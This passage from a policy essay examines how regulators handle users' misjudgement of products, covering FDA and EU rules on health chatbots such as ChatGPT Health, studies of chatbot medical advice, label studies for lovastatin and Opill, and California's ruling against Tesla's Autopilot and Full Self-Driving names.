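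A chatbot that discusses symptoms does both constantly, so it could hardly qualify as a wellness product across all its answers. Losing that status would remove the wellness policy's protection, but the FDA would still have to show a medical purpose to treat the chatbot as a device.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, the day after the FDA published the two documents. It is a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, and get advice on diet and exercise. The company said the product supports medical care without replacing it and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It reported that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

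Some of these suggestions, such as planning a workout, fit easily within the wellness policy. Explaining a test result is harder to classify. If someone uploads a blood test showing high potassium and asks what it means, a useful answer has to mention kidney disease and medicines that raise potassium. It would be odd to call that answer unrelated to diagnosis, although OpenAI can reply that helping a patient understand a doctor's test is different from making the diagnosis.

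### The European rule

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses a similar concept, "intended purpose". Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as detecting or treating an illness. Article 2(12) defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in its clinical evaluation. This list is shorter than the American one and omits uses that the manufacturer merely knows about. The regulation's recitals add that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

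The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach in 2012, under an earlier law. BioSemi sold a system that recorded electrical activity in the human brain, and a competitor, Brain Products, argued that this made it a medical device that needed certification. BioSemi replied that the system was not meant for medical use. The court held that a product for studying a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose, regardless of what the product can do.

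Article 7 goes further than the definition by banning text, names, trademarks and pictures that may mislead users or patients about what a device is for, how safe it is or how well it performs. A manufacturer may not credit the device with functions it lacks, create a false impression about treatment or diagnosis, leave out a likely risk, or suggest uses beyond the intended purpose. A misleading name or picture can break this rule even if the manufacturer makes no false statement. For example, if a manufacturer called a certified symptom checker with a 90% success rate "Never Miss", the name could be unlawful even if the instructions gave the correct figure.

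But Article 7 applies only to devices, so it doesn't cover a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose, however much users overestimate its medical ability. General consumer law still forbids misleading advertising for such a chatbot, but it requires no review before release. The European rule is better than the American one at specifying how a device can mislead, but probably worse at covering products whose makers deny that they are devices. ChatGPT Health can't yet serve as a test case in Europe, because OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the launch.

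### What chatbots produce and what people do with it

These definitions would matter little if chatbots avoided specific medical advice, as their terms suggest they do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether they do in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria for software that is not a device, instructed the models to stay within those limits, and then presented them with preventive-care and emergency scenarios.

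Both models met the criteria when responding about preventive care. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's gave the kind of specific, urgent direction that the FDA associates with devices. Some of the advice to ordinary bystanders involved treatment that only trained clinicians should give.

The FDA has since relaxed the criteria, so it might now tolerate some single recommendations that the researchers would have counted as device-like. This affects the emergency result less, because the January guidance still keeps time-critical software under oversight. But the study also exposes the weakness of a rule based on intent. The researchers showed that the models' output resembled that of a device. Because the legal test is what the companies meant the models for, a company could accept all of these results and still maintain that its chatbot is not a device.

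Chatbots could also mislead users about their limits by no longer mentioning them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 images divided equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They searched each answer for disclaimers telling the user that the model was not a doctor or could not replace professional advice.

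The share of answers to the written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. If disclaimers occurred at random, someone who asked ten written questions would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 2022 and about a 9% chance in 2025.

The decline in disclaimers does not prove that users became more confident, because the count leaves out fixed notices elsewhere on the screen and people may have ignored the disclaimers when they were common. The legal significance is clearer, because a company can tell regulators that its terms rule out medical use while its product hardly ever displays that restriction to a user asking about a lump. The disclaimer in the terms then affects the product's legal status more than what users believe.

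The third study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), measured what people do with a chatbot's advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

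| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. They were at least 60 percentage points worse at naming a condition than the models were alone. Part of the problem was that people often left out symptoms the model needed. The model still mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but people often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording mattered too. When two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

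The trial did not record how reliable participants expected the chatbot to be, so it does not measure the perception gap directly. But it shows how large the gap could be if people took a published accuracy figure at face value. Someone who read that a model identifies the condition 95% of the time, and expected to do as well when using it, would overestimate their chance of success by 60 percentage points. A regulator who tested the model alone would still find the 95% figure accurate.

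There are good reasons not to read the trial as proof that chatbots harm patients. The participants were only imagining their symptoms, and the control group, many of whom used search engines, did no better at choosing the level of care. The models are also old, and newer ones may recover some of the missing information by asking better follow-up questions. Testing that would still require human participants, because the improvement would be in how the model interacts with people.

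### Looking past a disclaimer

Defenders of the intended-use rule can reply that the FDA doesn't have to believe a disclaimer. In July 2025, the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a fitness wristband maker, about a feature that estimated the wearer's blood pressure every day. WHOOP had maintained that the feature was for wellness, not medicine. The FDA relied instead on what the feature did, answering that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

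Six months later, the FDA changed which products it treats as medical devices. Under its January guidance, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure counts as a wellness product if the maker has validated the blood pressure values and makes no medical claims. The FDA can therefore look past a disclaimer, but it decides when to do so, and companies can't predict this from the statute alone.

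The FDA would have a stronger case against ChatGPT Health than against a chatbot with no health features. OpenAI designed the product to take in medical records, suggested that people use it to understand test results, and published the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health. Under the eCFR's text, design, statements and knowledge of actual use can all be evidence of intent. The FDA could still lose, because OpenAI also stated that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, and some of the suggested uses are harmless.

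For an ordinary chatbot, the FDA might have little evidence of intended use beyond the company's knowledge that people ask it about their health. If that were enough to make a chatbot a medical device, the same reasoning could apply to search engines and online encyclopaedias, whose operators also know that people use them for health questions. Few people would want the FDA to review an encyclopaedia as a medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges the agency not to use the word "device" for tools that fall outside the statutory definition. By contrast, Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

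One partial solution is to regulate only the product's medical function, as the FDA already does for products that combine device functions with others. This works well if the company has built a separate health section. In a general chatbot, the same model answers questions about chest pain and birthday presents, and a conversation can move from one to the other, so the boundary is much harder to draw. This gives companies a reason not to build a dedicated health service, which may have better safeguards, because the FDA can more easily identify it as a medical function than the same answers given in an ordinary chat window.

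Even if the FDA used its powers fully, the intended-use doctrine would cover only part of the perception gap. It can cover cases where people use a product for something its maker disclaims, but not cases where they understand the product's purpose and misjudge how well it works. Suppose two health chatbots have the same advertising, terms and 80% accuracy. If users expect 80% accuracy from one and 99% from the other, perhaps because the second writes more confidently, the second is more dangerous. The intended-use test doesn't distinguish between them. Reviewers could consider the difference once both products count as devices, but only if they ask for evidence about users.

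### What the FDA has considered since

The FDA has been discussing such evidence, mainly for products that already count as devices. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI in mental health. According to an account on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, the agency is interested in separating systems that a clinician supervises from those that diagnose or treat patients on their own. The account also notes that consumers may not be able to tell a device that needs FDA permission from a wellness app that doesn't. Users may therefore misunderstand the regulation itself and wrongly assume that someone has checked a product.

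Experts at the meeting also worried about chatbots outside the FDA's reach. According to MedTech Dive, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using one for mental health. A chatbot's claim to be a therapist directly contradicts its maker's disclaimer. The drafters of the intended-use regulation had little reason to consider whether a chatbot's output counts as a statement by the company.

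In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The paper is not guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation. For a general chatbot, the main question is which generative AI functions are devices in the first place. A summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out that the paper does not explain this.

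For functions within the paper's scope, the FDA would judge risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high. Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive, because the agency would look at the substance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge an answer's reliability. The agency has also noted that a conversation can begin with general information and become more directive.

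If these ideas became rules and covered a health chatbot, the FDA might still miss the problem that Bean and colleagues found. The paper suggests starting with benchmark tests of the finished product, not just of the underlying model. Two of the ten elements Innolitics lists bear on overreliance. One treats false confidence as a safety failure, and the other looks at communication, including automation bias. A chatbot could do well on both and still fail in use, because benchmarks don't show whether a worried person will mention the stiff neck that suggests their headache is dangerous.

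The FDA would then ask for some confirmation in more realistic conditions. Testing the product on questions from real patients might reveal symptoms that patients leave out, but not how they would act on the replies. Conversations with trained actors would be more realistic, but an actor may describe a case more completely than a patient would. Only a study in which ordinary people use the chatbot and decide what to do would test the whole sequence. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA has emphasised that it may not need a prospective clinical study in every case. That is sensible for low-risk products, but for a chatbot that advises patients whether to seek emergency care, such a study would probably be worth its cost.

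The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring after it. This would clearly help with products that change often, because a study of last year's model may be of little use to patients using this year's. One suggested method is for clinicians to review samples of real output, but a clinician who reads a correct answer in a log can't see that the patient misunderstood it and stayed at home. To detect that, the company would have to follow up with users, or at least ask them what they took the answer to mean.

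RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA had received more than 500 comments by November. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency plans to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices. The FDA has also listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices for the current fiscal year. Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years. It notes that the FDA released a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue the main guidance documents until years later.

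## Nonprescription drugs and home-use devices: approval that tests user understanding

When a company asks to sell a prescription drug over the counter, regulators usually already know what the drug does in the body, but not how people will manage without a doctor. Buyers have to work out from the package whether the drug suits them, take it correctly and recognise when to stop. Before approving the change, the FDA therefore asks companies to test whether ordinary people can do these things.

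US law gives the FDA a clear basis for testing user understanding. The agency's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains that a drug is misbranded if the required wording on its label is not "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual". An accurate label can therefore still break the law. The intended-use doctrine, by contrast, depends on the maker's aims.

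### Three kinds of consumer study

In a label comprehension study, people read the proposed label and answer questions about it with the label still in front of them. Many questions describe an invented person, such as a man with diabetes who wants to take the drug, and ask whether that would be okay. A guess would be right half the time, so the interviewer also asks why. The FDA advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer may pick it because it sounds responsible.

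Participants in label comprehension studies don't need to want the drug. The FDA's (2023) briefing document on Opill, a contraceptive pill, explains that anyone should be able to pick up a package and understand it. These studies usually enrol 300 to 600 people at market research sites, so the samples are varied but not random.

People can understand a warning about someone else and still fail to apply it to themselves. For example, someone may know that people with liver disease should avoid a drug without thinking of their own hepatitis as liver disease. A self-selection study therefore asks participants whether the drug is okay for them to use. A health professional takes their medical history afterwards, because asking first would draw their attention to the relevant parts of the label. If a drug is especially dangerous for one group, the company recruits members of that group, usually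 without telling them why.

In an actual use study, participants take the drug home and use it for weeks or months. This is the only one of the three that examines behaviour, and even here researchers often depend on diaries that participants fill in themselves. Diaries and calls from nurses can also remind people to take the drug, and ordinary customers won't get those reminders. Researchers have to exclude anyone the drug might seriously harm, so they can't observe what those people would do with it at home.

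### Setting the pass mark in advance

Before a study starts, the company identifies the most important messages and sets a target for each, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The target is typically 90% for critical messages and for getting people who must not take a drug to decline it, and 85% for self-selection in the general population.

The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of participants who answer correctly has to reach 90%, which guards against a sample that happened to do unusually well. In a study with 477 participants, like the main Opill label study, about 93% have to answer correctly, compared with 96% in a study with 100, so companies have a good reason to run larger studies.

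Participants also take a short reading test. The FDA doesn't consider years of schooling a reliable substitute. It typically asks for about a third of the sample to read at or below an eighth-grade level (age 13 or 14), because it estimates that about a third of the population does. Without this requirement, a label could pass because the participants were good readers, even if it was unclear to millions of buyers.

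The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) sorts participants into four groups:

| | Drug is suitable | Drug is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses the drug | A (correct) | B (incorrect) |
| Person declines the drug | C (incorrect) | D (correct) |

The company can calculate the share of correct decisions among all participants, (A + D)/(A + B + C + D), among those who chose the drug, A/(A + B), or among those who shouldn't take it, D/(B + D). The FDA often cares most about D/(B + D), because it concerns safety. But it leaves out group C, the people who could have benefited and declined. A label so alarming that everybody refused the drug would score 100%. A similar test for AI would reward warnings that make people underestimate a system, unless the regulator also counted the useful tasks that people stopped giving it.

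### Lovastatin

Lovastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug that Merck sold as Mevacor, went on the US market as a prescription drug in 1987. According to Merck, the FDA began reviewing a nonprescription version in 1999 and rejected it after advisory panels met in 2000 and 2005. Merck tried again in 2007.

Merck meant the product for people at moderate risk of heart disease: men 45 or older and women 55 or older, with LDL ("bad") cholesterol between 130 and 170 milligrams per decilitre and one other risk factor. To judge whether the product was right for them, buyers had to know their LDL level from a blood test and consider it along with their age, sex and other risk factors. Healthier people were not supposed to buy it because they had little to gain, nor were sicker people, who needed a doctor.

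The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* describes the main study, SELECT, in which more than 1,400 people at 14 sites looked at the product in a simulated shop and could question a pharmacist. Of the 662 who saw a label based on LDL cholesterol, 34 correctly chose the drug and 439 correctly declined it, so 71.5% made the right decision.

About 72% of the 662 participants were right about whether the drug suited them, which is worse than it looks because at least 66% would have been right if everyone had declined it. Universal refusal would have produced more correct decisions than the participants made if more than 34 unsuitable people had chosen the drug, which is very likely given what they said they would buy. Wolfe's *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter* cites an FDA medical officer's finding that about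 75% of those who decided to buy the drug were unsuitable for it. Wolfe worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the application, but the analysis was the FDA's.

Participants judged whether the drug was suitable for them before deciding whether to buy it, so the two figures come from different stages of the study. The FDA doesn't consider purchase decisions a reliable substitute for self-selection, because price and other factors can affect them. Merck replied, according to HBW Insight, that the purchase stage gave many people another chance to consider whether the drug suited them. Only 20% to 25% of those who changed their minds at that stage mentioned cost. But if Merck was right, the purchase figures should have been the more favourable ones, and even by those figures the drug was unsuitable for three in four would-be buyers.

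About a fifth of the would-be buyers had such a low risk of heart disease that there was no evidence the drug would help them. They would mostly have wasted money, though they would also have risked side effects. People who were already ill faced a greater danger. About 30% of participants with heart disease, diabetes or a past stroke wanted to buy the drug. Half of those in this group who already took cholesterol medicine said they would switch, which for most would have meant a weaker treatment.

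Better wording probably wouldn't have solved the problem. FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC-Switch Application Not Convincing* (2007) reports that many participants understood what the drug was for and who shouldn't take it. The FDA's social science reviewers found that it was hard to convey how to use cholesterol numbers and risk factors to decide whether to take the drug, no matter how well Merck designed the label.

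The advisory panel generally agreed that lovastatin was safe and effective, but it voted 11–2 that the study had not shown that consumers could choose appropriately, and 10–2, with one abstention, against approval. One of the dissenters, Thomas Pickering of Columbia University, argued that many people who needed statins weren't getting them and that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. In January 2008 the FDA refused again and asked Merck for a revised label and more data. The agency kept a working drug on prescription mainly because it doubted that consumers could judge whether the drug was right for them.

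### Opill

The FDA approved norgestrel, the drug in Opill, as a prescription contraceptive in 1973. Users have to take it at about the same time every day. FDA reviewers pointed out that people know when they haven't used a condom, but someone who takes this pill at irregular hours may not realise that they could become pregnant. In June 2022 HRA Pharma applied to sell Opill without a prescription.

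The label comprehension study tested 14 critical messages, each with a target of 90% comprehension. The FDA's reviewers reported in May 2023 that the label missed the target on seven. *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023), which explains the approval, is more favourable. It says that the company met most of the thresholds and that two failures deserved attention. Only 83% of participants understood that they should use a condom or other barrier for the next two days after missing a tablet or taking one more than three hours late. Only 76% understood that the pill doesn't work as emergency contraception after sex.

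The second mistake is clearly overestimation, since these people credited the pill with an ability it lacks. FDA staff recommended a message about missed tablets on the blister pack, where users would see it every day, and a statement on the front of the carton that Opill isn't an emergency contraceptive. HRA Pharma agreed. Murry reports no new study of whether the added messages worked.

The company had more success with the group at greatest risk. In a study of 206 people with current or past breast cancer, 95% correctly declined the drug (confidence interval 91% to 97%). But only 5% had limited literacy, far below the third that the FDA normally wants, so the study provides little evidence about how people with limited literacy would do.

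The actual use study followed 883 people for up to 24 weeks, and 30% of them reported taking more tablets than they had received. Among the rest, 39% reported taking more than one tablet on at least one day. Murry thought over-reporting was more likely than overdosing, and suspected the design of the electronic diary, confusing prompts or payments that rewarded extra entries. Neither the company nor the FDA found a definite cause. The study therefore couldn't establish whether people took the pill every day, which was the main thing it was supposed to measure.

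The FDA approved Opill anyway in July 2023. After excluding participants with impossible records, Murry estimated 4.4 pregnancies per 100 person-years (confidence interval 1.9 to 8.8) and expected a rate of perhaps 7 or somewhat higher in ordinary use. The rate for condoms and spermicides is between 14 and 28. At the start of the study, 35% of participants were using no contraception. Even if many people used the pill imperfectly, it would probably prevent a large number of unintended pregnancies.

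The advisory panel had voted unanimously in favour, relying mostly on clinical experience and earlier research. The problems in the user studies didn't greatly trouble its members. A critic could reasonably ask what such studies are for if a product can do this badly in them and still get the panel's full support.

 

The same rate of misunderstanding can do very different amounts of harm, which is probably the best reason to judge products differently. Most people who want a contraceptive can safely take Opill, but lovastatin was unsuitable for most of those who wanted to buy it. The FDA describes its thresholds as targets, not "hard stops", and weighs each failure against the product's benefits. This is sensible, but it makes decisions harder to predict and allows a strong belief in a product's benefits to outweigh poor evidence about its users.

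### Adding a condition to the sale

For years, a company could sell a drug without a prescription only if its label could include everything buyers needed to know. The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) removed this limit by letting companies add a condition that helps ensure people choose the drug correctly, use it correctly, or both. For example, buyers might have to complete an online questionnaire that blocks the sale if their answers show the drug is unsuitable.

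In a trial of another statin, rosuvastatin, participants used a web app that guided them through the decision, and the results suggest that this could work where the lovastatin label failed. PACE-CME's *Web application aids consumers in self-assessment of statin eligibility* reports that the app's first result agreed with a clinician's assessment for 1,085 of 1,196 participants (90.7%). The lower confidence limit was 88.9%, above the 85% target. In Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe Effective Nonprescription Statin Use*, Steven Nissen, who led the trial, says that earlier applications relied too much on labels, which consumers tend not to read well.

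The trial isn't directly comparable with SELECT, which used a different drug and different participants, and only 4.1% of the people in the trial had limited literacy. Outside a trial, a determined buyer could also change an answer and try again. Still, the questionnaire spares buyers the hardest step, which is understanding how their age and cholesterol determine whether the drug suits them. They still have to report both accurately.

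### Testing how people handle a device

People can understand the instructions for a home-use device, such as a glucose meter or an injector, and still press the wrong button. Human factors validation tests for such errors. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks device makers to identify critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. People who resemble the real users then perform these tasks with the finished device in realistic conditions, while observers record errors and near misses and ask what caused them.

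The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as patients and nurses. If one user in ten makes a certain error, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing it. If one in a hundred does, the chance is only 14%. The test is therefore good at finding common design faults but can't show that rare errors are absent. The maker has to examine each serious error and consider whether a change could prevent it, rather than meet a general pass rate.

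Device makers should remove a hazard through design if they can. If they can't, they should add protection, such as a guard or an alarm, and rely on warnings and training last. Suppose that patients often lift an injector from the skin too early and lose part of the dose. The maker could print a warning to hold it in place for ten seconds, but a faster injector would also protect people who never read the warning. Opill's makers had fewer options, because it is hard to redesign a tablet so that nobody can forget to take it.

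### What could carry over to AI

A developer of general-purpose AI could likewise choose critical messages and pass marks in advance. The messages could cover limits that matter across many uses, such as that a chatbot can invent sources or can't call an ambulance. The developer could let several hundred people, a third of them with limited literacy, use the product and then ask what they would expect it to do in an emergency. Asking them to explain their answers would help to separate understanding from lucky guesses.

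Such a study would show whether people know that a limit exists, but not whether their expectations match how reliable the system is. Drug studies have the same weakness, because they mostly test whether people make the right decision, not how well they expect the drug to work. To measure the perception gap, researchers would have to ask people for a numerical estimate, such as how many of ten citations will be genuine, and compare it with the system's record. Trials of drug fact boxes, which give readers figures on benefits and harms, come closer to doing this.

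Self-selection studies would need a larger change, because a drug's suitability depends on the person, while a chatbot can be suitable for one of a lawyer's tasks and unsuitable for the next. Researchers could give participants a set of tasks and ask which of the chatbot's answers they would use without checking. The FDA's four groups would then contain tasks instead of people. Group B would contain the tasks on which participants overestimate the chatbot, and group C those on which they underestimate it.

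Actual use may be easier to study with software than with pills. With users' consent, a developer can record what they ask and whether they open the cited sources, rather than rely on diaries like those that spoiled the Opill study. But the developer would still have to ask people what they did after closing the chat.

Conditions on use could work for a few dangerous functions. For example, a chatbot could ask about warning signs before advising someone with a headache to stay at home. This might prompt people to mention some of the symptoms that participants left out in the Oxford trial. A questionnaire before every kind of task would be much less useful, because people would soon click through it.

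The preference for design over warnings probably carries over best to AI. If a chatbot checks each legal citation against a database and withholds any it can't find, it protects lawyers who trust it too much as well as those who don't. The same check can be used with the next model. It wouldn't remove the perception gap, though, and might widen it, because a lawyer who never sees an invented case may stop checking whether the real ones support the argument.

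A requirement to pass on every critical message would not carry over to general-purpose AI. If a product has a 90% chance of passing on each of 14 messages, and the results are independent, it has a 23% chance of passing on all of them. With 100 messages, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. A regulator would have to test only a selection of uses or tolerate many failures, and either choice would leave a lot to its judgment.

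The pace of drug studies would not suit AI either. HRA Pharma began the Opill actual use study in September 2019 and won approval almost four years later, even though the FDA had approved a tablet with the same dose in 1973. AI developers can replace a model several times in that period. Even Opill's label changed between the actual use study and the application, and the FDA accepted results obtained with the older label.

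Software regulators could borrow the agency's practice of asking for new tests after certain changes. The 2010 guidance lists new uses, new groups of users and substantial changes to the label. For AI, the list could include a new function, name or style of answer. But an update can also change a model's error rate without changing anything users see, so their beliefs about the model may suddenly become wrong. Regulators would therefore also need to require new tests when performance on critical tasks changes. Short surveys of existing users would be more practical for this than another two-year study.

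## California's case against Tesla's product names

No US regulator asks companies to test how people understand the name of a driver-assistance system, though the FDA asks for such tests of nonprescription drug labels. Tesla sold driver-assistance systems as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) for years before the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that the names misled buyers. The DMV's case concerned what Tesla's advertising led people to believe, and it did not allege that the software was defective.

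The car industry grades automation from Level 0, where the car only gives the driver information such as lane warnings, to Level 5, where it can drive itself anywhere. Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2, so the driver must supervise them constantly.

### From the first accusation to the final order

The DMV licenses the companies that make and sell cars in California, and state law forbids them from making untrue or misleading statements in advertising. The agency began investigating Tesla in 2021. Press reports date its formal accusations to 2022, but the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) gives November 2023. The later date is probably that of an amended complaint, which is how Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California’s Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025) describes the November 2023 filing.

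The accusations concerned the two names and a sentence Tesla had used since May 2021, which described a system designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV said Tesla's cars could not do this when the company published the sentence and still could not.

In June 2024, administrative law judge Juliet Cox denied Tesla's request to dismiss the case, because Tesla hadn't shown that the DMV would necessarily lack relevant evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). She held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and sent the DMV a proposed decision on November 20. She found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

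On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, which would have stopped production at a factory with about 20,000 workers. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot or lose its dealer licence for 30 days, though some news reports gave the period as 90 days. *Tesla Ordered To Rename Autopilot Or Face Sales Suspension In California* (Stumpf, 2025) noted that the remaining threat appeared to cover only Autopilot. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

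The California DMV announced on February 17, 2026, that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*). In January, Tesla had dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada.

Neither announcement mentions a study of what drivers believed before or after the change. The DMV checked Tesla's wording, which is much easier than checking beliefs, and owners who expected too much because of the old name might not notice the new one. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" also keeps the phrase that the judge considered false and adds a word that contradicts it. The new name may still correct drivers' expectations, but someone would have to ask drivers to find out.

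The case was also slow, as Tesla complied about five years after the investigation began. The company had been using the name Autopilot since 2014.

### What a reasonable consumer would believe

California courts usually judge advertising by its effect on a reasonable consumer. They ask whether the advertising could mislead a significant portion of the public, or of its target customers, even when they act reasonably. The regulator therefore doesn't need to show that a particular buyer was fooled, and it can win even if most buyers understood the product correctly.

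Cox applied this reasoning to FSD in an analysis that Daily Dot quotes in part. She concluded that the name would probably lead a reasonable consumer to believe the car could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention". She then compared that belief with the facts and found it wrong technologically, because the system needed supervision, and legally, because the driver remained responsible for the car. Her approach is close to measuring a perception gap, but she mostly inferred the belief and didn't put a number on it.

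The fullest account of Cox's reasoning is Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which also reports that she considered surveys of people who had seen the marketing. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, is openly critical of Tesla's claims, but it quotes the decision several times. According to these quotations, Cox called the name Full Self-Driving "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She considered the name Autopilot ambiguous, but thought Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead buyers while keeping the ability to deny doing so.

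Tesla had long maintained that "autopilot" refers to the system in an aeroplane, which handles much of the flying but still needs a pilot. The comparison is accurate, but it may not help drivers. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, told a Miami jury in 2025 that the name creates "a mismatch in the consumer's head", because autopilot works so well in aviation that people expect the same of a car. Pilots learn what an autopilot can't do, but most drivers have experienced one only as passengers, who don't have to supervise it.

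Tesla's warnings didn't change the judge's conclusion. The marketing described trips with no action by the driver and, according to Electrek, suggested that only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy. A buyer who then read that they must supervise the car could reasonably take the instruction as a formality for regulators or insurers, and still believe the car could drive itself as its name implied.

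Precedent also supported discounting disclaimers. In 2008 a federal appeals court applying California law held that a reasonable shopper need not check the ingredients on the side of a Gerber snack package, which had pictures of fruit on the front, to correct a misleading impression from the front. Tesla's warnings were more prominent than a list of ingredients, so the comparison isn't exact, but the same principle applies if the warning contradicts a claim made in the product's name.

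Tesla replied that the sentence about trips described a future product, but Cox pointed out that it was in the present tense. The company also argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" to mean that the car fully drives itself. In 2024, however, its lawyers had argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because it makes little sense to expect buyers both to ignore the words "self-driving" and to read them as a promise about the future.

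### Tesla's defence

The strongest part of Tesla's case is that it told drivers the truth. In a February 2024 filing, it said that it "repeatedly and explicitly makes clear" that its cars are not autonomous. It has kept making this argument since the ruling. Days before the DMV confirmed its compliance, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order. Tesla called the order "deeply flawed", according to Konnath (2026), *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla says that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing the warnings, and that the agency presented no evidence that California consumers were actually confused.

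If every buyer saw a clear warning, it is fair to ask for evidence that many still misunderstood. Tesla may have supplied some. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that the company's own polling expert found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about the systems' capabilities because of their names. The figure is hard to interpret because "partly confused" could cover anything from a small doubt to a belief that the driver can sleep. But a third is a significant portion under California's test. It would also mean that only about two-thirds of buyers understood, well short of the FDA's usual 90% target for drug labels.

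In a statement quoted in KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*, Tesla also stressed that "not one single customer came forward" in the case. This is weak evidence that customers weren't misled, because people who overestimate a system have no reason to complain until it fails, and some will blame themselves when it does. KTVU did find owners who said they had never been misled. One explained that the car gives drivers a "strike" if they take their hands off the wheel, which suggests that she may have learned more from the product's design than from its name.

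Tesla's two other defences had less to do with what drivers believed. It invoked the constitutional right to free speech, but US courts don't protect misleading commercial speech, so that defence largely depends on showing that the names weren't misleading. *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reported Tesla's other argument, that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. This argument failed, but it gives regulators a good reason to object early. The longer a name stays on the market, the more the company has invested in it and the fairer its complaint about a late change will seem.

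### Whether names change beliefs

The judge's inference about FSD is close to common sense, but for Autopilot we have some independent evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, which FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) lists as Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. IIHS told participants the names but not the manufacturers, and asked what would be safe to do while using each system.

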